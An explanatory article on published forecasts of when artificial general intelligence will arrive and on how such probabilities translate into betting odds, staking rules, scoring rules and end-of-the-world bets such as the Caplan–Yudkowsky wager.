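# Probabilities of near-term AGI and how they are expressed as bets

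## What is being forecast, and how to read a date or a percentage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A chess program is not AGI because it can only play chess. Researchers, professional forecasters, company executives and commentators have published estimates of when AGI will arrive. Some estimates give a year, and others give a percentage chance that AGI will arrive by a stated year. A few people have bet money on their estimates.

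Published estimates of when AGI will arrive vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from experts surveyed in April and May 2026. The pooled forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said AGI already exists (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026).

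Some of this spread comes from disagreement about the future. The rest arises because the questions define AGI differently and the numbers measure different things.

### Three families of definition

Definitions of AGI differ on whether test results, the ability to do paid work, or somebody's judgment would prove that it has arrived.

Under a test-based definition, a system is AGI once it passes a fixed set of tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used a well-educated adult as the standard. They divided human thinking into ten domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gave each a tenth of the total score, so that 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their score does not directly predict automation. *Measuring Progress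 Toward AGI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, takes a similar approach and sets out a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

The Metaculus question is also of this type, because it is a four-part test. 80,000 Hours considers the test too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other AI. It also considers the test too lax because it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

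Other forecasters define AGI by paid work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander counts any AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher bar. The system must beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its running costs must stay below a ceiling. These definitions come closest to what most people care about, but they are hard to check because nobody can test an AI system in every occupation.

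Some questions avoid that difficulty by counting AGI as having arrived when a named person, company or panel says it has. In a 2022 tournament, for example, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting contests, put it at 1%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Such a question is easy to settle, but the forecast then depends partly on how cautious Bostrom is, which definition of AGI he favours and whether he comments at all.

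A question can also mix these families. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question uses a work-based definition, but forecasters predict whether more than half of the panel will agree that a system meets it.

Forecasts of a panel's verdict are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the Institute reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A comment under the post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records the correction that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the state of AI best matched the rapid scenario. These claims are very different, because someone who is certain that 23% of a panel will say yes gives no chance to a majority saying yes.

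### How a definition can move a date by decades

The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey's forecasts of a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations will become fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later.

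This seems to make little sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out. Perhaps respondents pictured a world in which machines do everything better but people still want human priests, or perhaps they did not think it through. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates. The gap persisted in the next round, which AI Impacts announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In December 2024, respondents put all tasks at 2042 and all occupations at 2098, and the survey's authors say it is unclear why the difference is so large, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers' answers evidently depend a great deal on how the question is worded, so neither date alone can be treated as the year in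 which "AI researchers expect AGI".

Forecasts differ partly because they date different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates the first existence of a capability from its wide deployment, and both from measurable effects on the economy. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. AI may spread faster than electricity did, since a company can distribute software almost instantly. Alexander also separates the stages, and gives an even chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years.

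Even the same term can mean different things in different sources. Sarma and colleagues describe "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, a wording from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI means doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder.

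The choice of definition also decides whether AGI is still in the future. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those that required a full human-like profile of abilities or efficient learning of new skills, and it could not be settled under work-based definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, so the details are open to dispute, but the results help explain how a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll could say AGI had already arrived. The poll's definition required only a wide range of intellectual tasks at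 the level of a well-trained person.

Differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement between forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who used the same definition as Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by 2029. The two groups were different people, and they made their forecasts more than three years apart.

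### Credence, distribution and median date

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 30% in "AGI by 2036" thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then, but would not be astonished if it did. If that person's credences are reliable, about three in ten of the claims they rate at 30% come true. AGI will arrive at most once, so the outcome alone cannot show whether 30% was a good estimate.

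A forecaster's full view is a probability distribution that divides 100% among all the possible dates and "never". Forecasters usually summarize it with a few dates. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, and the quartiles are the years for 25% and 75%. Alexander's 25%, 50% and 75% dates are 2027, 2034 and 2045. He therefore gives a 25% chance each to AGI arriving by 2027, between 2027 and 2034, between 2034 and 2045, and either after 2045 or never.

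The median date is not a prediction that AGI will come in that year. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AGI will not arrive between 2027 and 2045. His distribution is also lopsided, with seven years between 2027 and his median but eleven between his median and 2045. This is common, because AGI cannot arrive before today but can be delayed without limit. Forecasters quote a median and seldom an average for the same reason, because a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no average date.

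*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) points out that a group's median forecast may shift because new people joined, even if no individual changed their mind.

### From a median date to a ten-year probability

A median date for AGI does not determine the chance of AGI within ten years. To estimate one from the other, a reader must assume something about the shape of the probability distribution.

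The simplest assumption is a constant chance each year. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not come before. The chance that it is still absent after 20 years is (1 − *p*)^20. If the median is 20 years away, this must equal 0.5, which makes *p* about 3.4%. The chance that AGI is still absent after 10 years is then 0.5^(10/20), or about 71%, so the chance that it has arrived is about 29%. For a median *m* years away, the general formula is:

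chance within *t* years = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*)

| Years until the median date | Chance of AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 50 | 13% |

Other shapes give very different answers. A forecaster who thinks that AGI depends on a steady build-up of computing power might hold a bell curve centred 20 years out with a standard deviation of five years, which gives only about 2% to the next ten years. Another, who thinks that present methods will either succeed soon or stall, might put 45% on the first ten years and 5% on the following ten. Both would report a median date 20 years out. Offered a ten-year bet priced as if the chance were 20%, the first would bet against AGI and the second would bet on it.

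Real forecasts sometimes come close to the constant-chance rule. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for all tasks was 2047, 24 years away. With that median, the rule gives a chance of 11% by 2027 and 23% by 2032. The survey's figure for 2027 was 10%, and 80,000 Hours puts the survey's 25% point at about 2032. The headline date of 2047 therefore came with a chance of roughly one in four within a decade.

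A distribution can put even more probability on the early years. In a comment on an online forum, Atkinson fitted a smooth curve to each individual forecast in a set and combined the curves. The result had a median of 2043, but it gave AGI a 28% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2024.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Many published forecasts depend on a condition that people often omit when quoting them. The AI Impacts dates assume that science continues undisrupted. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that war, regulation or a collapse in funding will halt AI research early enough to prevent AGI by 2047. That reader would lower the survey's 50% to 45%. For most of their analysis, Sarma and colleagues similarly assume that investment and technical improvement continue, though at varying rates.

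The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 rests on a stronger condition. The panel answered in two steps. The median expert first gave an 80% chance that a majority of panellists will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. Then, supposing that this happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the middle date, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. To remove the condition, multiply each percentage by 0.8:

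| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

The unconditional median then falls in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. The products are approximate, because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

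Unless its terms make an exception, a bet on AGI by 2050 loses whether the research fails or a war stops it. The unconditional probability is therefore the one to convert into odds.

### Model releases as reference points

Forecasters often judge an estimate by which AI systems existed when somebody made it. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030*, for instance, gives little weight to the superforecasters' 2022 numbers because they came before ChatGPT and before reasoning models. The main dates are these:

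- **2020:** GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could write fluent text from a short prompt.
- **November 2022:** ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which reached 100 million users within two months.
- **March 2023:** GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model.
- **Late 2024:** the first reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.
- **2025:** agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November. The evaluator METR estimated that it could complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a person nearly five hours.
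- **2026:** stronger agents, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). By November 2026 the share was above 90%, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) records.

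## How a probability becomes betting odds

A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by some year also gives it an 80% chance of not arriving by then. The odds against it are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. For any probability *p*, the odds against are (1 − *p*) to *p*.

Suppose someone risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*. The expected gain is the winnings times the chance of winning, minus the stake times the chance of losing:

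expected gain = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability, the credence at which the bet is worth neither taking nor refusing:

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A person who risks $10 to win $90 breaks even at 10/100, or 10%.

| Probability | Odds against | Winnings at which a $10 stake breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | $190 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | $90 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | $40 |
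| 50% | 1 to 1 (evens) | $10 |
| 90% | 1 to 9 | $1.11 |

Differences between small probabilities matter a lot to a bettor. Lowering the probability from 10% to 5% more than doubles the winnings needed to break even on a $10 bet, while lowering it from 55% to 50% raises them only from about $8 to $10.

Bettors can also trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff in dollars equals the probability of the event, so its price in cents is the break-even probability in percent. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in pounds, in which a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon has an expected payoff of £*x* to someone whose credence in rain at noon is *x*.

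Accepting a bet shows only whether a person's credence is above or below the break-even probability. Someone who bets on AGI by 2030 at 9 to 1 presumably gives it more than 10%, but the figure could be 11% or 95%. If the same person turns down 4 to 1, the credence probably lies between 10% and 20%. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) applied this to Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed during his lifetime. If Wegener had offered to risk 1 to win 4, he would in effect have claimed at least a 20% chance of vindication, and his opponents would have had to accept that figure or bet against it.

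### A worked example

Two people who assign different probabilities to an event can both expect to profit from the same bet on it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better systems speed it up further. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that such an explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

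Take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, and suppose he buys from Erdil, for 35 cents, a contract that pays $1 if this happens.

| | If it happens | If it does not | Expected gain by his own credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (50%) | gains 65 cents | loses 35 cents | 0.5 × 65 − 0.5 × 35 = 15 cents |
| Erdil (20%) | loses 65 cents | gains 35 cents | 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 65 = 15 cents |

Both men expect to profit because each calculates with his own credence, but only one of them can, since whatever one wins, the other loses. Both would accept any price between 20 and 50 cents, and at 35 cents each expects to gain the same amount.

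A real contract would need more careful terms. In the interview, Erdil said "10-20%" over the next three years, a period that ends in late November 2029, almost a year after the deadline in Patel's summary. If the chance is the same each year, 20% over three years means about 14% before 2029, and Erdil's expected gain at 35 cents rises to about 20 cents. The two would also have to agree on how to tell whether an AI is more competent than every human expert.

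Patel reports that both men thought their probabilities were not hugely different, since either one calls for a serious plan. For a bettor, though, odds of 4 to 1 are very different from even odds.

### Belief as willingness to bet

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently came up with the idea of using bets to measure belief in the 1920s, as the philosopher Donald Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey rejected measuring a belief by the strength of the feeling that goes with it, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Someone eating a slice of bread, for example, is confident that it is not poisonous but has no strong feeling about it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He proposed measuring this by offering the person bets and finding the lowest odds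 they would accept.

In de Finetti's version, the bettor gives a single number. In Gillies's account, a psychologist asks Mr B to name a price for a contract on some event, and decides only afterwards whether he must buy or sell, and how much. He would name a low price if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he doesn't know which, it is safest to name his real credence. Someone who believed 50% but said 60% might have to pay 60 cents for a contract worth 50 cents to him.

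De Finetti tried the method on his students, who named prices for the results of Italian football matches. He also invited the porter to join in, who nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

Gillies thinks betting measures many beliefs reasonably well, but cannot measure belief in a universal scientific law. Such a law covers endlessly many cases, so nobody could ever collect on a bet that it is true. Conversely, a bettor could never lose a bet that AGI will come "eventually", so a bet on AGI needs a deadline.

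Bets also supply an argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a credence of 51% in a statement and 51% in its denial, which adds up to 102%. By those credences, 51 cents is a fair price for a $1 contract on each. If the person buys both for $1.02, exactly one pays out $1, so they lose 2 cents whatever happens. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets, like this one, that guarantees a loss to the person who accepts it.

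The same mistake is easy to make with timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to AGI before 2031, 30% to AGI from 2031 to 2040, and 50% to a later date or never. At those prices, buying a $1 contract on each outcome would cost the forecaster $1.10 and return $1. If the three figures added up to 90%, a bookmaker would buy the contracts from the forecaster for 90 cents and collect $1. Ramsey and de Finetti's theorem, which Gillies sets out in full, is that a person's betting prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they satisfy the axioms of probability. It is less clear how much this proves about belief. Ramsey mentioned the danger of a sure loss only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes considerable debate about what he intended to show and whether any version of the argument is cogent.

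Avoiding a Dutch book does not make a forecast accurate. Erdil can assign probabilities of 20% and 80%, and Kokotajlo 50% and 50%, without either exposing himself to a sure loss. A third person could still profit from both by buying the contract from Erdil at 25 cents and selling it to Kokotajlo at 45. That person keeps 20 cents whatever happens and needs no opinion about AI. In *Bets and Beliefs* on Marginal Revolution, economist Alex Tabarrok reports that fellow economist Noah Smith once arranged bets with two people this way so that he could not lose. Each thought Smith was an idiot for making the bet, and neither bet revealed what Smith believed.

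### Why people refuse bets

There are good reasons to turn down a bet that looks favourable, so the economist Bryan Caplan is too harsh when he argues (Econlib, 2021) that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about.

The size of the stake matters. A person with £500 in savings would be foolish to bet all of it on tomorrow's weather, even at good odds. Ramsey saw that money bets should therefore be small, but worried that people might not bother to think about them. He proposed measuring stakes in "utility", meaning how much an outcome is worth to the person. Gillies doubts that anyone can measure utility satisfactorily, so he would keep to money and look for a stake large enough to make the person think but too small to harm their finances.

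A person may also have no exact credence. De Finetti's theory requires a single price at which someone would buy or sell a bet. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) explains that the statistician Cedric Smith proposed two prices instead. The person buys below the lower price, sells above the higher one, and may abstain in between. Erdil's "10-20%" fits Smith's proposal well. Under that reading, Erdil would bet on the explosion at 5 cents and against it at 35, and could decline at 15 without contradicting himself.

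De Finetti and Leonard Savage replied that such a person gives up money they could have made. In their example, a seller offers 100 tickets that each pay €100 if an event happens, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another 100 at the same prices that each pay €100 if it does not. Someone with a credence of 63% buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. Someone with a range of 53% to 73% buys only the 53 cheapest on the event and the 27 cheapest against it, and ends up €90 worse off than the first person whether or not the event happens.

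The example is less damaging than it looks. Vicig and Seidenfeld object that the person in it judges each ticket separately, which they consider an unacceptable account of how someone with a range of probabilities would choose. The missing €90 is the profit on ten more tickets on each side, which together cost €910 and are certain to pay €1,000. Nobody needs an exact probability to see that this is a good purchase. De Finetti and Savage themselves conceded that nobody would really accept every bet the theory calls for. They meant it to describe an idealised person who had thought the question through.

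The most serious worry about a bet on AI is that the other side may know more. Suppose that Erdil, at 20%, receives an offer of 35 cents from a stranger who might work at an AI company and have used an unreleased model. Suppose he also thinks such an offer is twice as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. His odds against the explosion then fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which raises his credence to 33% and cuts his expected gain from 15 cents to less than 2. A commenter on Caplan's Econlib post learned this in childhood, after losing three or four bets to a brother while feeling completely sure of winning each one. The commenter concluded that the brother was probably right whenever he was willing to bet.

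De Finetti's procedure makes this problem worse because it lets a better-informed opponent choose the winning side. The opponent's choice is also what gives the forecaster a reason to state an honest price. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), Tabarrok suggests assigning the sides by coin toss instead. The forecaster still doesn't know in advance whether a high or a low price would be better for them, and the opponent can no longer use better information to choose a side.

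### How much to stake

A favourable bet can still ruin someone who stakes too much on it. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 what fraction of their wealth a person should stake to make it grow fastest over a long series of bets. If *b* is the winnings for each dollar staked, the fraction is:

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

A win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + *fb*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The long-run growth rate depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers, *p* log(1 + *fb*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*), and Kelly's formula gives the fraction *f* that maximizes that average.

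With a credence of 20% and odds of 9 to 1, the fraction is 0.2 − 0.8/9, or about 11%. A person with $10,000 would stake about $1,100 and end up with about $20,000 after a win or $8,900 after a loss. Someone who staked 30% of their money each time would grow poorer over a long series of such bets, even though each bet is favourable, because the frequent losses would outweigh the occasional large wins.

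With the contract at 35 cents, Kokotajlo would stake 23% of his wealth under the formula, and Erdil would stake 43%. These are large stakes for one uncertain forecast. The formula treats the credence as exactly right, but a modest error can change the stake a lot. If Kokotajlo's credence were 40% instead of 50%, his stake would fall to about 8%. Many gamblers bet half the Kelly amount or less for this reason. The formula also assumes that a dollar is worth as much after a win as after a loss, which is doubtful for a bet on AGI.

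The size of a stake can be better evidence of a credence than the decision to bet. Someone who follows Kelly's rule and stakes 1% of their wealth at 9 to 1 has a credence of 10.9%, just above the break-even value of 10%. Few people follow the rule exactly, and many keep their bets small out of caution, but a $100 bet by a wealthy person is still little evidence of a high credence.

### Scoring forecasts without an opponent

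A scoring rule can give forecasters a reason to be honest even when they have no one to bet with. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950 that requires only a stated probability and an outcome. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not.

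The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes 20% and considers reporting something else:

| Reported probability | Score the forecaster should expect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

The expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the difference between the report and the real credence. Without the squaring, anyone who thinks an event unlikely would do best to report 0%. The incentive to report honestly also depends on how an organiser awards prizes. If only the top forecaster wins anything, an extreme forecast may be worth the risk.

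Comparing two people's Brier scores amounts to making them bet. If the explosion happens, Kokotajlo scores 0.25 and Erdil 0.64, which puts Kokotajlo 0.39 ahead. If it doesn't, Kokotajlo scores 0.25 and Erdil 0.04, which puts Erdil 0.21 ahead. Kokotajlo is in effect risking 0.21 to win 0.39, which breaks even at a probability of 35%, the midpoint of their two credences. A forecasting tournament therefore sets up something like a bet between every pair of contestants, without anyone having to find an opponent or agree on odds.

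### Bets as evidence

Tabarrok's case for public betting began in 2012, when the statistician Nate Silver, whose model favoured Barack Obama, offered a critic a bet on the election. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, called the offer inappropriate. Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution that a well-designed bet gives a forecaster a reason to be accurate and no reason to favour a candidate. Silver's model gave Obama a 75% to 80% chance of winning, which implies odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 on, and Silver should have been willing to take either side at those odds. Tabarrok calls betting a tax on bullshit because it costs people more when they don't mean what they say.

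Agreeing on the terms of a bet also forces people to make specific claims, as the blogger Adam Ozimek points out in a remark Tabarrok quotes in Marginal Revolution. This may be the most useful effect of a bet on AGI, since forecasters define AGI so differently.

Caplan, writing on Econlib (2017), accepts that the result of a single bet usually gives an onlooker only slight evidence. The Erdil–Kokotajlo numbers support this. Kokotajlo gave the explosion 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did, so if it happens, an onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should put about 71% of their trust in Kokotajlo. If it does not happen, they should put about 62% in Erdil.

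Caplan puts more weight on long records. He had won 14 bets out of 14 by then, and he compares a betting record to a tennis ranking, which is far more informative than any one match. The strength of such a record depends on how likely each bet was to succeed. The chance of winning all 14 was about 1 in 16,000 if each was a coin toss, but 23% if each was 90% likely to succeed. Commenters under both Econlib posts say that Caplan tends to bet on things staying as they are. A record of such bets gives little information about whether someone would recognise a real break with the past, such as AGI. One commenter suggested that he publish 50 or 100 predictions with probabilities each year and score them.

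Hanson proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions, with prices that would serve as a public measure of expert opinion. His example of a neglected forecaster was Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather. Corbyn had been betting against a bookmaker whose odds came from Britain's official weather service. Over six months he made 25 bets a month, won 80% of them and earned an average return of over 90% per bet. This approach suits weather, where many questions are settled every month, better than AGI by 2036, which is a single question that takes ten years to settle.

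The economist Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author on the blog, disagrees with nearly all of this. According to Econlib's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Cowen fears that an obligation to bet would be a tax on ideas, and says that people's investments are their real bets. On Marginal Revolution, he compares small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team, because people make them to express themselves and the real reward is pride. He would look at whom people marry and how they spend their time and money to learn what they think.

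Caplan answers that investments combine too many questions. A share index depends on economic policy, the strength of the economy and investors' appetite for risk, while a bet can isolate one claim. The index's price may also already reflect a correct forecast, leaving the forecaster no reason to buy. Caplan is right about this. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could hold ordinary shares because they think share prices already reflect this, or because they don't know which companies would benefit. Cowen is more persuasive about motives, since the reputation a person could gain from a $100 bet may matter more to them than the money.

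A different objection is that a bettor's confidence is poor evidence that the bettor is right. Commenters on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, compared an engineer who offers to bet that an electronic circuit design works with another who presents an analysis showing why it should. A buyer can check the analysis, but the bet shows at most that the first engineer believes in the design, and may not show even that if the engineer is willing to lose money to persuade people. Another commenter observed that a suicide bomber's willingness to die for a belief is no reason to share it.

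The reply on the same page is that people do learn from the confidence of those with good judgment. Many investors would want to know that a famously successful investor had bought a company's shares, even without knowing why. The purchase is informative because the investor has a track record. Bets on AGI take so long to settle that almost nobody can build a track record from them alone, so onlookers have to judge a bettor on shorter-term forecasts, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year.

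## Why a bet on AGI is not an ordinary bet

Ordinary betting odds are based on the assumption that a dollar won is worth as much as a dollar lost. That assumption often fails for AGI. If AGI kills everyone, nobody can spend the winnings, and if it makes everyone very rich, another thousand dollars will hardly matter. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid progress in AI. One reader asked what there was to win, since neither side would still care about the bet once AGI had arrived.

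### What winnings are worth after AGI

Let *m* be the value of a dollar after AGI, as a fraction of its value today. Suppose someone with credence *p* in AGI by some deadline can risk an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and no money changes hands until the bet is settled. A loss costs dollars at full value, because it happens in a world without AGI. A win brings dollars worth only *m* each. The bet breaks even when:

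*p* × *m* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *a*

The person will therefore bet like someone whose credence is:

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, so someone who gives AGI a 50% chance would pay at most about 9 cents for a contract worth $1 if AGI arrives.

| Value of a dollar after AGI | Bets like, if credence is 20% | Bets like, if credence is 50% | Bets like, if credence is 90% |
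|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| $0.50 | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| $0.25 | 6% | 20% | 69% |
| $0.10 | 2% | 9% | 47% |
| nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows *m*, which has to be averaged over very different futures. A person might think that AGI brings a 30% chance of extinction and otherwise makes people so rich that a dollar is worth a seventh of what it is now. For that person, *m* is 0.7 × 1/7, or 0.1. It can also be greater than 1. Someone who expects AGI to take their job but not lower their rent may need money more afterwards, and at *m* = 2 a person with a credence of 50% would bet as if it were 67%.

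The adjustment can prevent a bet between people who disagree strongly. Erdil gave an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 50%, so without the adjustment they could trade a contract at any price between 20 and 50 cents. But Kokotajlo has said that he values money before AGI much more than money after it. If his *m* were 0.1, he would pay at most 9 cents, while Erdil would not sell for less than 20 if he valued money equally before and after AGI. If both men used 0.1, they could trade again, at a price between about 2 and 9 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would conclude that both thought the explosion very unlikely.

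The believer does even worse if they have to pay the stake at the start. The money is gone whether or not AGI comes, and the payout arrives only when dollars are worth *m*. A believer should pay at most *p* × *m* for a $1 contract, which is 5 cents in the example, and less after counting lost interest.

### Paying the believer first

An up-front bet avoids this problem by paying the believer while money is still useful. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version in 2007. Suppose one person expects the apocalypse in 2020 and another expects it in 2030. The second pays the first a fixed sum every year until 2020. If the world still exists then, the first pays back twice that sum every year until 2030.

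The usual form has only two payments. A sceptic pays *S* now and receives *R*, adjusted for inflation, after *T* years if the event has not happened. If the sceptic had invested the money at a real interest rate *r*, it would have grown to *S*(1 + *r*)^*T*. The repayment the sceptic should expect is (1 − *p*) × *R*. Setting the two equal gives the break-even probability:

*p* = 1 − *S*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *R*

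A sceptic with a lower credence than this expects to come out ahead.

The best-known example began in January 2017, when Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The bet runs for almost exactly 13 years. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 grows to $129 in that time, so the break-even probability is 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. The answer depends heavily on the interest rate:

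| Real interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky is about extinction, so AGI could arrive without settling it. If AGI did every job on Earth by 2028 and people survived, Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan the $200. Caplan would also win, but couldn't collect, if someone who controlled an AGI deliberately used it to end the world.

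Reading 35% as a boundary between the two men's beliefs would be a mistake. Yudkowsky commented under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his. He had lost two large bets in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on the world's survival. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky's help.

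The economist Scott Sumner asked under the same post how the bet differed from any other loan, given that nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends. This is a serious objection, and it changes the calculation. The formula above counts the $129 that Caplan could have saved at full value in every case, but savings are as useless after extinction as an unpaid debt. Write *K* for the sum the savings would have grown to. If a dollar after the event is worth *m*, the sceptic breaks even when:

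*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*R* − *K*) / (*m* × *K*)

With *m* = 1, the break-even probability is 35%, as before. With *m* = 0.1, it is about 85%, and it rises to 100% as *m* falls to zero. A person who would otherwise have saved the $100 should therefore take Caplan's side however likely they think extinction is, provided they trust Yudkowsky to pay. The 35% applies only to someone who would have spent the money and enjoyed it before extinction.

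Yudkowsky's side of the bet has the same weakness. Expecting the world to end is a reason to borrow, but if it did end, neither a bank loan nor a debt to Caplan would have to be repaid. Yudkowsky gained from the bet only if he could not borrow elsewhere for less than 5.5% a year after inflation, or if he wanted the publicity.

Caplan has since repeated the bet on much worse terms for the borrower. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, an advocate of pausing AI development, who will repay $500 plus inflation if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Doubling the money in under four years means a real interest rate of more than 18% a year.

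The loan to Kokotajlo is about AGI itself. A lender gave him $1,000, and he will pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Ignoring interest, the lender breaks even if the probability of AGI is 1 − 1,000/1,100, or 9%. But the loan lasts about seven years, and at 2% a year $1,000 would grow to $1,149. The break-even probability is then minus 4%, which means the lender would do better earning 2% elsewhere even if AGI were certain not to come. The bet only makes financial sense for a lender who could not earn more than about 1.4% a year after inflation.

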